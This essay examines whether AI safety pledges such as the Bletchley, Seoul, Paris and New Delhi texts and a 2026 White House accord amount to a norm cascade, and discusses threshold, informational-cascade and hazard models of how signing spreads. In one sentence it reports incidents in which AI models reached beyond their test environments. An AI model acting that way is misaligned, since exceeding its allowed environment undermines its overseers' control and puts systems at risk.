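# Measuring Whether AI Safety Norms Are Taking Hold or Only Gathering Signatures

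## What a norm cascade is, and which AI pledges are in question

A norm cascade is the rapid spread of a standard of behaviour through a group once enough members have adopted it that the rest feel pressure to follow. Political scientists use the term mainly for states. Votes for women and the ban on anti-personnel landmines both spread this way, with a few countries acting first and dozens following within a short time.

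Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed declarations and voluntary commitments on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The signatures might be the beginning of a norm cascade, or they might mean very little, because signing requires almost nothing of a government or company, and either can have plenty of reasons to sign that are unrelated to the standard in the text. To tell which, it helps to know how norms have spread before and exactly who has signed what.

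### The norm life cycle

In the standard account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the American political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The standard applies to actors in a particular role, such as doctor, state or AI developer. "Appropriate" means that these actors ought to follow the standard and that others disapprove when they don't. If every AI company happened to release its models on a Tuesday, that would be a regularity rather than a norm, because nobody would object to a release on another day.

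Researchers can also detect the "ought" because people who break a norm tend to explain themselves. The United States gave reasons for continuing to use landmines in Korea, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that without a norm against mines it would have had nothing to explain. They treat such explanations as evidence that a norm exists, and keep them separate from evidence about conduct. Researchers need this separation to test whether norms change behaviour, because defining a norm by the behaviour would make the test circular.

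They then divide the career of a norm into three stages, each with its own actors, motives and mechanism.

In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to share their strong views about how people should behave. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea, though they add that many act on a new understanding of their own interests. Norm entrepreneurs often persuade by redescribing a familiar practice until it looks wrong. In most cases, though not in that of women's suffrage, somebody also has to write the norm into a treaty or the rules of an international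 body before it can spread widely, because states cannot coordinate their disapproval until they know what counts as a violation.

If persuasion succeeds with enough states (very roughly a third of them), the norm reaches a tipping point. It also matters which states are persuaded, because some are critical, meaning that the norm's aim cannot be achieved without them. France and Britain could be critical to a ban on landmines because both produced them, but a country that neither made nor used them could not.

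In the cascade that follows the tipping point, states that already hold the norm, international organisations and campaign networks press the remaining states to adopt it. They do this through socialisation, which means diplomatic praise and censure, sometimes backed by sanctions or rewards. Finnemore and Sikkink give three motives for yielding. A government wants legitimacy abroad, partly because its own citizens judge it by what other countries think of it. It also wants to belong, and its leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves.

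Women's suffrage is their best-documented case, with figures from a statistical study by Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from a suffrage movement at home. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, when countries began giving women the vote without such pressure. This change in the source of pressure matters at least as much as the change in speed, because a fast run of adoptions would not be a cascade in this sense if every government were still responding to its own campaigners.

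The last stage is internalisation, in which actors follow the norm without weighing up whether to conform, so there is hardly a motive left to describe. Much of this comes from professional training, and the rest from repetition and habit. Medical schools teach doctors to put life above everything else, armies teach soldiers to give up their lives for a strategic goal, and trained professionals bring their values with them when they take government jobs.

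This makes an internalised norm very hard to see. No government today announces that women may vote at the next election. The speeches, excuses and refusals that revealed the norm in its earlier stages have stopped, and Finnemore and Sikkink note that political scientists tend to overlook such norms for this reason. The silence is also ambiguous, because if AI companies stopped arguing about whether to test their models before release, testing might have become routine, or everyone might have lost interest in it. To tell which, an observer has to wait until following the norm puts a company at a disadvantage and see what the company does.

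### Four things that "support for a norm" can mean

Saying that a country or company "supports" a norm can mean any of four things. Endorsement is signing or publicly backing a text, whatever the signer does afterwards. Formal adoption is writing the norm into one's own rules, as when a state ratifies a treaty or passes a law, or when an AI company publishes a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Compliance is acting in line with the norm, for whatever reason. Internalisation is following the norm as a matter of course, even when that is expensive.

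Actors can skip some of these or do them out of order. A company can test its models thoroughly without ever signing anything, or it can sign, publish a careful policy and then ignore it. Sociologists call a lasting gap between policy and conduct "decoupling."

Compliance and internalisation are the easiest pair to confuse, because they can look identical from outside. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, for example, 16 AI companies promised to invest in cybersecurity to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that has spent a fortune on training a model and sells access to it would guard the weights from thieves and competitors even without the pledge, so it can comply fully without the norm having any effect. A company that kept paying for tight security around a model with little commercial value left but real potential for misuse would be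 better evidence of internalisation.

The landmine ban shows the same thing for states. A country that has never owned a mine was already complying before it signed, so its compliance doesn't show that signing changed its behavior.

### The pledges

Six pledges make up the main record. The earliest is a set of voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House (2023) announced eight more that September, and Apple became the 16th the following summer, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024).

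Three of the other pledges are declarations by governments at a series of international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England, in Paris and in New Delhi. Companies made the remaining two, at the Seoul summit and at the White House. The text of the Seoul commitments, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), begins with the companies' names. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name the signatories of the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

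| Date | Pledge | Who signed | Who declined or was absent | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | White House voluntary commitments | 16 companies (7, then 8, then Apple) | xAI absent | To make sure products are safe before the public gets them |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | States outside the summit | To work together on identifying the risks of frontier AI |
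| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia | DeepSeek absent | To assess severe risks, set thresholds and publish a safety framework |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and international bodies | The US and the UK declined | To make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe |
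| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and international bodies, including the US, the UK and China | Nigeria and South Africa absent | To widen access to AI and its benefits, through voluntary schemes |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 6 companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI) and President Trump | Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign | To run internal controls on frontier models and let outsiders audit them |

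Sources give different totals for the New Delhi Declaration because countries were still joining when they were published. The declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) names Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala as the three that joined in the next few days. The AI Impact Summit (2026) text on an Indian embassy's website lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not the other two.

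A more serious problem with reading the rise in government signatures, from 28 to about 60 to 91, as the early part of a cascade is that the governments signed a different text each time. MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology, describes the Bletchley Declaration as heavily focused on safety. The AI Impact Summit declaration has the most signatures but the least to do with safety norms. It never uses the word "safety". Its short passage on "secure and trusted AI" favours "industry-led voluntary measures", and the rest concerns access, skills, science, energy and growth. Companies at New Delhi made separate commitments. The first of these, in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is to share evidence on how people use AI at work, which may be useful to governments but does not restrict anyone's models.

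The American record shows how much depends on the text of a declaration. The United States signed at Bletchley in 2023, declined at Paris and endorsed at New Delhi. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the Paris meeting to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, led the American delegation in New Delhi. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), his message there included a rejection of global governance, yet his government endorsed the declaration at the same summit. That endorsement should not be counted as a return to the 2023 position. The Paris refusal is more informative, since a government that stays out while about 60 others sign accepts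 a little embarrassment.

The company totals of 16, 16 and 6 mislead in the opposite direction, by making it look as if support collapsed. All seven companies that signed in July 2023 signed again at Seoul, and four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also signed the Accord. The Accord has few signatories mainly because it came out of a single lunch for American executives. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thought of it after a conversation at a state dinner the week before and circulated a draft before the lunch. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were both there, but their companies did not sign, although they had signed in 2023 and at Seoul. A company can decline a text for many reasons and still do everything in it. The six signatories have since set themselves a deadline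 of 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, though the pledge remains voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### The four norms inside the pledges

Much of the language in these texts is too general to break. The Seoul commitments are the exception, with four norms specific enough to track over time: testing for severe risks before release, setting thresholds in advance, publishing a safety framework, and accepting outside checks.

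The Seoul companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover both the model and its safeguards, so a company cannot assume that its filters work.

The companies agreed to state in advance the threshold at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to explain how they chose it. Outsiders, including the company's home government where appropriate, should have a say in the choice. If a company cannot keep the risk below its threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the most demanding promise in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text, and keeping it under pressure would be better evidence of internalisation than keeping any of the others.

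The promise to publish a safety framework had to be met by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. That deadline makes it the easiest of the four promises to check, and it is also the easiest to satisfy with a document alone.

The weakest norm the companies agreed to in Seoul was accepting outside checks. They would consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and would explain "how, if at all," governments, academics or the public take part in assessing their models. Read literally, the second commitment could be met by explaining that nobody outside takes part. The 2026 Accord, two years later, is firmer on paper because its four layers of control include an independent external auditor. However, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) goes through all four layers, and they omit two other norms from Seoul, a threshold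 for halting a model and a published framework.

Some of this unevenness is consistent with earlier research. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses about which norms spread well. Clear, specific norms seem to do better than vague ones, as do norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short. The campaign against landmines, for example, could show photographs of the injured. A threshold for a dangerous capability guards against a harm that mostly has not happened yet, through a chain of events that experts still dispute, so on this account it should spread more slowly. The Accord gives some support to this idea, because one of its pledges addresses a harm that had already occurred. Its signers promised to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects that wording with a run of incidents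 at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

### Whether the theory applies to companies

An obvious objection to applying this theory to AI developers is that Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about norms that "set standards for the appropriate behavior of states". States need their citizens' consent and have a permanent place in a society of other states, whereas companies have customers and shareholders and may not last. xAI was a separate company when it signed at Seoul, but by the time of the Accord it belonged to SpaceX, as Rugaber and colleagues mention. When a signer changes owners, it is unclear who is still bound by the promise.

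The objection is weaker than it seems, because the idea of a cascade did not begin with states. Finnemore and Sikkink took the term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for social norms within a country, and they cite Lawrence Lessig's work on how gentlemen in the American South gave up duelling. They also acknowledge in a footnote that campaigners sometimes bypass governments and lobby companies, as they did with McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich boxes.

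The motives behind a cascade have fairly close counterparts in business. AI companies watch one another constantly and have reputations to lose, and the Accord's signers agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that states are readiest to endorse international norms when their elites' legitimacy is in doubt at home. The industry signed the Accord nine days after the poll, which fits that pattern rather well. It fits the sceptical reading equally well, since a company in trouble with the public has good reason to sign a pledge that demands little.

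The comparison is weakest for professions. Doctors and lawyers go through long training and answer to bodies that can end their careers, while AI researchers need no licence and answer to no disciplinary board. AI engineers do move between a small number of companies and take their habits with them, so testing before release could become part of what competent developers do. But that norm would have to spread through hiring and imitation, without the institutions that spread norms in the older cases.

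The theory was never meant to handle competition. A country that gave women the vote lost nothing to a neighbour that refused, but an AI company that holds back a model for three months of tests may lose customers to one that does not. Its peers can therefore push it to abandon a norm as well as to adopt one. Critical actors also make up a larger share of the field in AI. The landmine ban spread even though the United States stayed out of it, whereas a threshold respected by all but one AI developer might achieve very little if that developer has the most dangerous model.

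Finnemore and Sikkink write that completing the life cycle, from emergence to internalisation, is "not an inevitable process", and that many new norms never reach a tipping point. They therefore reject the premise of a second objection, that the model only runs forwards and assumes every good idea is eventually internalised. Their example is the temperance movement, which campaigned internationally against alcohol. It was powerful, and many of the people who ran it also ran the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery, but it never gathered the critical mass that those two did.

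This only partly answers the charge of inevitability. The three stages account for a norm that stalls before its tipping point, but not for one that gains support and then loses it, except in the remark that established norms must compete with new ones. The summit declarations look more like the second case. Governments agreed at Bletchley that frontier AI posed risks they should study together, and a little over two years later more than three times as many endorsed a text in which growth and access had replaced safety.

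## Counting signatures and modelling how they spread

A total of 91 endorsers means little without a benchmark, and the obvious one is the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it. They offer this tentatively, because scholars had found statistical evidence of tipping points but had no theory of why they occur and could not predict where one would be.

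### The one-third threshold and its two cases

Finnemore and Sikkink's two cases are women's suffrage and the landmine ban. By 1930, twenty states had adopted women's suffrage, about a third of those that then existed. By May 1997, about 60 states supported a landmine ban, again roughly a third, and Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states then "ratified" the treaty in December.

"Ratified" is a mistake for "signed." The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Joining the Mine Ban Convention* reports that 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, when it opened for signature. (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ottawa Landmines Convention* (1997) lists 123, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Ratification comes later, when a state consents to be bound, and in most countries it needs parliament's approval. The Arms Control Association's *The Road to 40* dates each early ratification,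 and only three, by Canada, Ireland and Mauritius, took place that December.

Counting ratifications instead of signatures puts the tipping point later. Forty-five states had ratified by the end of September 1998, and 67 had ratified or acceded shortly before the treaty came into force on 1 March 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*. The United Nations had 185 members at the time, so ratifications passed one third somewhere between those dates, roughly a year after the cascade had supposedly happened. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest in a footnote that a treaty's entry into force may be a useful proxy for critical mass. This treaty needed 40 ratifications and received the 40th, from Burkina Faso, on 16 September 1998, so the proxy also puts critical mass well after the rush to sign.

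The jump is hard to interpret even as a count of signatures. The 60 states of May 1997 had backed a ban in principle, whereas the 122 of December had signed a treaty that wasn't open for signature any earlier. Much of the curve's steepness therefore comes from when signing opened. Support clearly grew a great deal in those seven months, and pressure from other governments may well be the reason, but the signature dates can't show who influenced whom.

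The suffrage figures have a different weakness, which is that some of the growth must have come from new states entering the system. If twenty states were a third of the total in 1930, there were about sixty states. Another 48 adopted suffrage over the next twenty years, making 68, more than existed in 1930. The starting figure is also uncertain, since Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, counts more than thirty countries with equal suffrage by 1930. The two counts probably use different lists of countries and different definitions of suffrage.

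Teele's account of how women got the vote is a bigger problem for the cascade reading. In 28% of countries, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage. In another 44%, it came gradually, after some men already had the vote. Teele argues that politicians in those countries acted when they faced serious competition and expected women to support their party. Neither route requires a government to care what its peers think. But Teele accepts that international opinion pulled governments towards equal political rights after the Second World War, so the disagreement is about how much of the curve peer pressure explains.

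The best evidence for a suffrage cascade concerns where the pressure for suffrage came from, which a count of adopting countries could not show. In *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, the study that Finnemore and Sikkink rely on, Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan followed 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. They found that national political and organisational factors lost influence over the century while international links gained it.

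In the one-third rule, "rarely before one third" means that a norm usually needs the support of a third of states to spread further, not that it will spread once it has that support. We can't estimate how often such norms go on to spread from two that succeeded. We would also need a list of norms that reached a third and then stalled.

Finnemore and Sikkink's other condition is that the early adopters include enough critical states. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing. Their example is South Africa under Nelson Mandela, which influenced other African governments in particular by supporting the landmine ban. The landmine case can't show which condition led more states to join, because both were met at almost the same time: France and Britain came to support the ban in mid-1997, within months of the total reaching 60. The second condition also risks circularity, because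 an analyst can easily decide afterwards that whichever states joined just before the rush were the critical ones. An analyst of AI pledges should therefore name the critical states and companies before looking at who signed.

### Why a group might tip

The standard explanation of tipping comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must act before that person will. For example, 100 people might be in a square where a riot could start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

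If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by a second person whose threshold is 2, the instigator breaks a window and nobody follows, even though the crowd is almost identical to the one that rioted. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The warning applies to signature counts, because a pledge with 90 signatories and a pledge with five might have had nearly the same underlying support.

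The general rule is short. Let $r(t)$ be the share of the group that has acted by time $t$, and let $F(x)$ be the share whose threshold is $x$ or lower. Then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

because the people acting in the next period are exactly those whose thresholds the current total has reached. The process stops where $F(r) = r$. A tipping point is a level of support just above which $F(r)$ is larger than $r$, so that growth feeds itself, and just below which it is smaller.

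Under this rule, the tipping point need not be one third. Suppose thresholds in a large group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The tipping point is about 14% if the average threshold is 25%, and about 37% if the average is 40%. In both groups almost nobody acts spontaneously, so somebody has to persuade the first 14% or 37% one by one. Finnemore and Sikkink give this job to norm entrepreneurs. How many people they need to persuade depends on how reluctant the others are, which will differ from norm to norm.

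Granovetter also gives an example that shows how the model could account for the influence of critical states. In a crowd of 100 where 48 have joined, a person with a threshold of 50% stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are the person's friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and the person counts each friend twice, the apparent share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. A government that gives more weight to Washington and Beijing than to other capitals would behave in the same way.

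The model is sensitive by design to small gaps in the thresholds, perhaps too sensitive. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity in the group's behaviour. Such randomness seems realistic for governments, which sometimes sign for incidental reasons such as a minister's travel plans.

A threshold also differs from a norm. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. Most governments on a long list of signatories could likewise have signed without believing in the text, because they didn't want to be the one that stayed out.

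In an informational cascade, people instead copy each other because they take other people's choices as evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which it is best to follow the person in front whatever your own information suggests. In its basic model, people queue and choose in turn whether to adopt something that costs 1/2 and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal odds. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability $p$, and can see what earlier people did but not their hints.

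The first person follows the hint. If the first two both adopt, the third should adopt even with a hint against it, because two adoptions are better evidence than one contrary hint. The fourth person knows this, learns nothing from the third person's choice, and so faces the same decision. Everyone afterwards adopts too. As the queue lengthens, the chance that it settles on the wrong choice approaches

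$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

which is about 25% when hints are right 70% of the time.

A foreign ministry with no AI experts might see that sixty governments have signed, assume their lawyers have read the text, and conclude that it is probably harmless. If many ministries reason this way, the last 50 signatures reflect no judgement about the text beyond that of the first few signatories.

Informational cascades also break easily. People in one are relying on very little information, so a small piece of public news can make them all change course. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that rests on sanctions or a wish to fit in, which grows more robust the longer it lasts. A norm cascade in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense is the sturdier kind, since governments in it face praise and censure. The two look the same while support is growing, but an informational cascade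 is more likely to collapse after a setback, such as a respected signatory's withdrawal.

### The 25% experiment

The 25% figure often quoted in writing about tipping points comes from a laboratory study. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. They saw only their own and their partner's choices. Every group soon settled on one name.

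The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. They ran five trials, each with one group in which confederates made up less than 25% and another in which they made up 25% to 31%. The old name survived in all five groups with the smaller minority, where on average only 6% of ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. Most participants switched in all five groups with the larger minority. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one trial, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

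This experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, because the researchers set the size of the minority and the groups should not have differed systematically in any other way. Its results are a poor basis for estimating a threshold in international politics. Centola and colleagues warn that they don't expect 25% to be universal, and in their model the threshold changes with how many past interactions people remember. Earlier theoretical work had suggested 10%, while observational studies of women in organisations had suggested 30% to 40%.

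Their 25% is the share of people who never give way, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink's third is the share of states that have adopted a norm, including any that would drop it under pressure. If a third of states sign a pledge but only half of those are committed to it, the committed minority is about 17% of states, and a minority of that size would have failed in every group in the experiment.

The incentives differ as well. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost money whenever they failed to match, so once enough people had switched, the rest did better by switching too. An AI company gains from matching its competitors on some things, such as a common format for reporting incidents. But it doesn't necessarily gain from matching a competitor that delays a release for safety tests, and may do better by releasing first.

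### Putting peers into a hazard model

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to work from records of who adopted what and when. The usual tool is a hazard model, a statistical model of the chance that an actor adopts in a given period, provided it has not yet done so. When adoptions can happen only on separate occasions, such as summits, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}} = \alpha_t + \beta x_{it} + \gamma \sum_j w_{ij}\, y_{j,t-1}$$

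The symbols mean the following.

- $h_{it}$ is the hazard, the chance that government $i$ signs on occasion $t$ if it has not signed before. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the chance between 0 and 1.
- $\alpha_t$ covers whatever makes signing easier or harder for everyone on occasion $t$, such as a softer text or a recent accident.
- $x_{it}$ stands for the government's own circumstances, for example its income or the strength of campaigners at home, and $\beta$ is the effect of those circumstances.
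- $y_{j,t-1}$ is 1 if government $j$ had signed by the previous occasion and 0 if it had not.
- $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$. The weights for each government add up to 1, so the whole sum is the weighted share of $i$'s peers that have already signed.
- $\gamma$ is the effect of those peers, and is the number a student of cascades wants to know.

Suppose a government with no signatories among its peers has a 10% chance of signing, and $\gamma$ is 2. Once half of its peers have signed, its chance rises to about 23%. If $\gamma$ were zero, the chance would stay at 10% however many peers had signed.

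To estimate the model, a researcher makes one row of data for each government on each occasion until it signs. The landmine treaty suits this method well. Landmine Monitor's *Status of the Convention* (2014) gives a signature date and a ratification date for each state that signed and later ratified. The ratification dates are the useful ones because they are spread out. Thirteen states ratified in the six months to the end of May 1998, and 32 in the next four months. Peer influence would produce that acceleration, but parliamentary timetables could too.

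A positive $\gamma$ still wouldn't prove influence. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street all put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it is raining. In the model, $\alpha_t$ absorbs a cause that affects everyone, but a cause that affects only one group of peers raises signing within that group and ends up in $\gamma$. Colonial rule affected the suffrage figures in this way. If one imperial government gave women the vote in several neighbouring territories over a few years, a hazard model with neighbours as peers would count this as influence between the territories.

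Similarity causes the same problem without any shared event, because friends tend to be alike, and so do allies. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. Both then gain weight because of their injuries, and it looks as though one friend's weight affected the other's. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that influence and similarity are normally confounded in this way. Separating them takes strong assumptions about how the process works, or measurements of everything relevant that the friends have in common.

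Public policy researchers have faced the same problem. Braun and Gilardi (2006) use "diffusion" only for cases in which one government's choice affects another's, and note that several governments can adopt the same policy independently. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compared a model in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they also learn from each other. The two models gave such similar results that much of the accepted evidence for policy diffusion could have arisen without any diffusion. Adam later simulated 49 states under both kinds of learning to look for patterns that would distinguish them.

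### Two processes with the same totals

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose each government that hasn't signed has a 30% chance of signing at each summit, regardless of what the others do. After one summit, 30% have signed. At the second, 30% of the remaining 70% sign, bringing the total to 51%, and a third summit brings it to 65.7%.

Now suppose signing is contagious, so that the chance a non-signer signs equals the share $y$ that has already signed. The next total is then $y + y(1-y)$. With no signers, nobody would ever sign, so suppose the host persuades the first 30%. The second total is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 51%, and the third is 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49, or 76%.

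| How governments decide | After one summit | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a 30% chance each time | 30% | 51% | 65.7% |
| By contagion | 30% | 51% | 76% |
| Independently, with chances of 30%, 30% and 51% | 30% | 51% | 76% |

Two summits can't distinguish independence from contagion, because the chance of signing at the second summit happens to be 30% in both cases. A third summit can distinguish them if the independent chance stays at 30%. But in the last row, governments ignore each other and find the third text more attractive, perhaps because the host has removed the demanding parts, and their totals match contagion exactly. Adding summits doesn't help if the independent chance can change each time, since some series of chances will reproduce any rising curve.

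The problem is worse in small groups. The gap between 65.7% and 76% is about 20 signatures among 190 governments, which would be hard to attribute to chance, but fewer than two among 16 companies.

The contagion formula can also produce a curve that appears to have a threshold, although the formula has none. The same rule applies throughout, and any starting share above zero leads to everyone signing. Starting from 1%, the totals are 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 28, 47, 72 and 92%, and someone looking at a graph of them would probably place the tipping point at about a quarter or a third. A curve that bends upward at around one third is therefore weak evidence that something changes there.

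### What the AI signatures can show

The AI summits would look like a cascade if their signature counts were running totals for a single text. The 28 countries at Bletchley were 15% of the United Nations' 193 members, the 60 or so signatories in Paris about 31%, and the 91 in New Delhi about 47%, though the last two figures are slightly too high because they include international bodies. If these were running totals, the hazard, meaning the chance that a remaining government signed, would have risen from 15% to 19% to 23%, as we would expect from contagion. The total would have passed one third between Paris and New Delhi.

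But each summit had its own text, and the shift from safety towards growth and access could raise the hazard even if governments did not influence one another. The lists of signatories were also not cumulative. The model cannot represent a government that signs, declines and then endorses, as the United States did, because it removes a government from the data once it has signed. A researcher could treat each summit as a fresh decision and include past signatures among a government's circumstances, but would then mostly be measuring governments' habit of repeating past decisions.

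When governments sign on the same day, most of the information about order is lost. Granovetter suggests measuring a person's threshold by how many others acted first, so governments that sign at the same ceremony all get the same number. They may have influenced one another heavily in the weeks before, while diplomats were comparing drafts, but the signature record doesn't show this. The three countries that joined the New Delhi Declaration in the days after 21 February did act in sequence, but three cases are far too few to estimate thresholds.

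Checking both of Finnemore and Sikkink's conditions is more informative than counting signatures alone. The United States and China are critical states because their companies build most of the strongest models. Both signed at Bletchley, but the total was well short of a third of states. In Paris the total came close to a third, but the United States did not sign. The New Delhi declaration met both conditions, but its text never mentions safety. On this record, no declaration mainly about safety has met both.

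Companies joined the White House commitments of 2023 on three occasions, which makes these pledges the closest thing in the AI record to proper adoption data. But the order in which companies joined may reflect when the White House approached each one, and any estimate of $\gamma$ would have to rely on 16 adoptions and no list of the companies that refused. At least seven of the 16 companies that signed at Seoul had already signed the White House text, so adding the two totals would overstate the spread.

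It is also unclear which group the 16 signatories should be measured against. They are a small share of all companies that train general-purpose models. Their share is large if only frontier companies count, but several signatories would then have to be excluded. For governments, the base could be all UN members, the states invited to the summit, or the few with a frontier developer to regulate. Support at Bletchley was 15% of UN members and close to 100% of invited states. An analyst who chooses the base after seeing the number of signatures can put almost any pledge above or below one third.

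### Data that would identify peer influence

The simplest improvement would be a pledge with a fixed text that stays open for signature, a published date for each adoption, and a list, drawn up in advance, of everyone who could sign. Treaties already work this way. A researcher could then see the order in which parties signed, and a change in the wording could no longer cause a rise in the hazard of signing.

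Estimating peer influence also requires non-signers to have different peers. If every government watches every other equally, the peer term in the hazard model is practically the same for all non-signers on a given occasion, and no statistical method can separate it from $\alpha_t$, the general conditions at the time. For governments, a researcher could use alliance or trade ties from before the pledge opened to test whether those with more signatories among their partners signed sooner. This may be impossible for frontier AI companies, because there are so few of them and they all watch each other.

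Stronger evidence of influence would come from a signatory that had a reason to adopt that its peers lacked. Suppose a new law in one country forces a company there to publish a halting threshold. If competitors not covered by the law then publish similar thresholds, and comparable companies with fewer ties to the first do not, influence becomes the most likely explanation. A host could run an even better test by inviting governments to sign in random order, much as Centola and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups, but foreign ministries are unlikely to agree to this.

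Safety frameworks are more promising than declarations for studying how norms spread, since companies publish and revise them on different dates and researchers can use the wording to trace what one borrowed from another. But a cluster of frameworks just before the Seoul deadline of February 2025 would reflect the shared deadline rather than companies influencing one another. Later revisions, and frameworks from companies that never signed at Seoul, would be better evidence of influence.

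Granovetter describes a similar test. David Dozier had records of the month when each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold method did worse than ordinary regression when women's circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. Granovetter still urges caution, because researchers could not have measured some of those circumstances before the period began.

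Finally, a researcher would need to know about domestic pressure, since adoption without a domestic campaign is the distinguishing sign of a cascade. For AI, this means recording whether each government faced campaigners, worried voters or a recent incident before it signed. A government that faced none of these but accepted a text that imposed real burdens would be a good candidate for peer influence. Because there are so few critical actors, a researcher will probably learn more from interviews and internal documents about why each of them signed than from any estimate of $\gamma$.

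## Statistical studies of human rights treaties

Researchers studying human rights treaties have most of the data that is missing for the AI pledges: fixed texts, dated ratifications, and decades of yearly ratings of how most governments treat their people. Like the AI pledges, these treaties are easy to join and hard to enforce. A government that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to retaliate, but other states have little reason to punish a government for torturing its own citizens, because it does them no direct harm.

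### Ratification and the worst offenders

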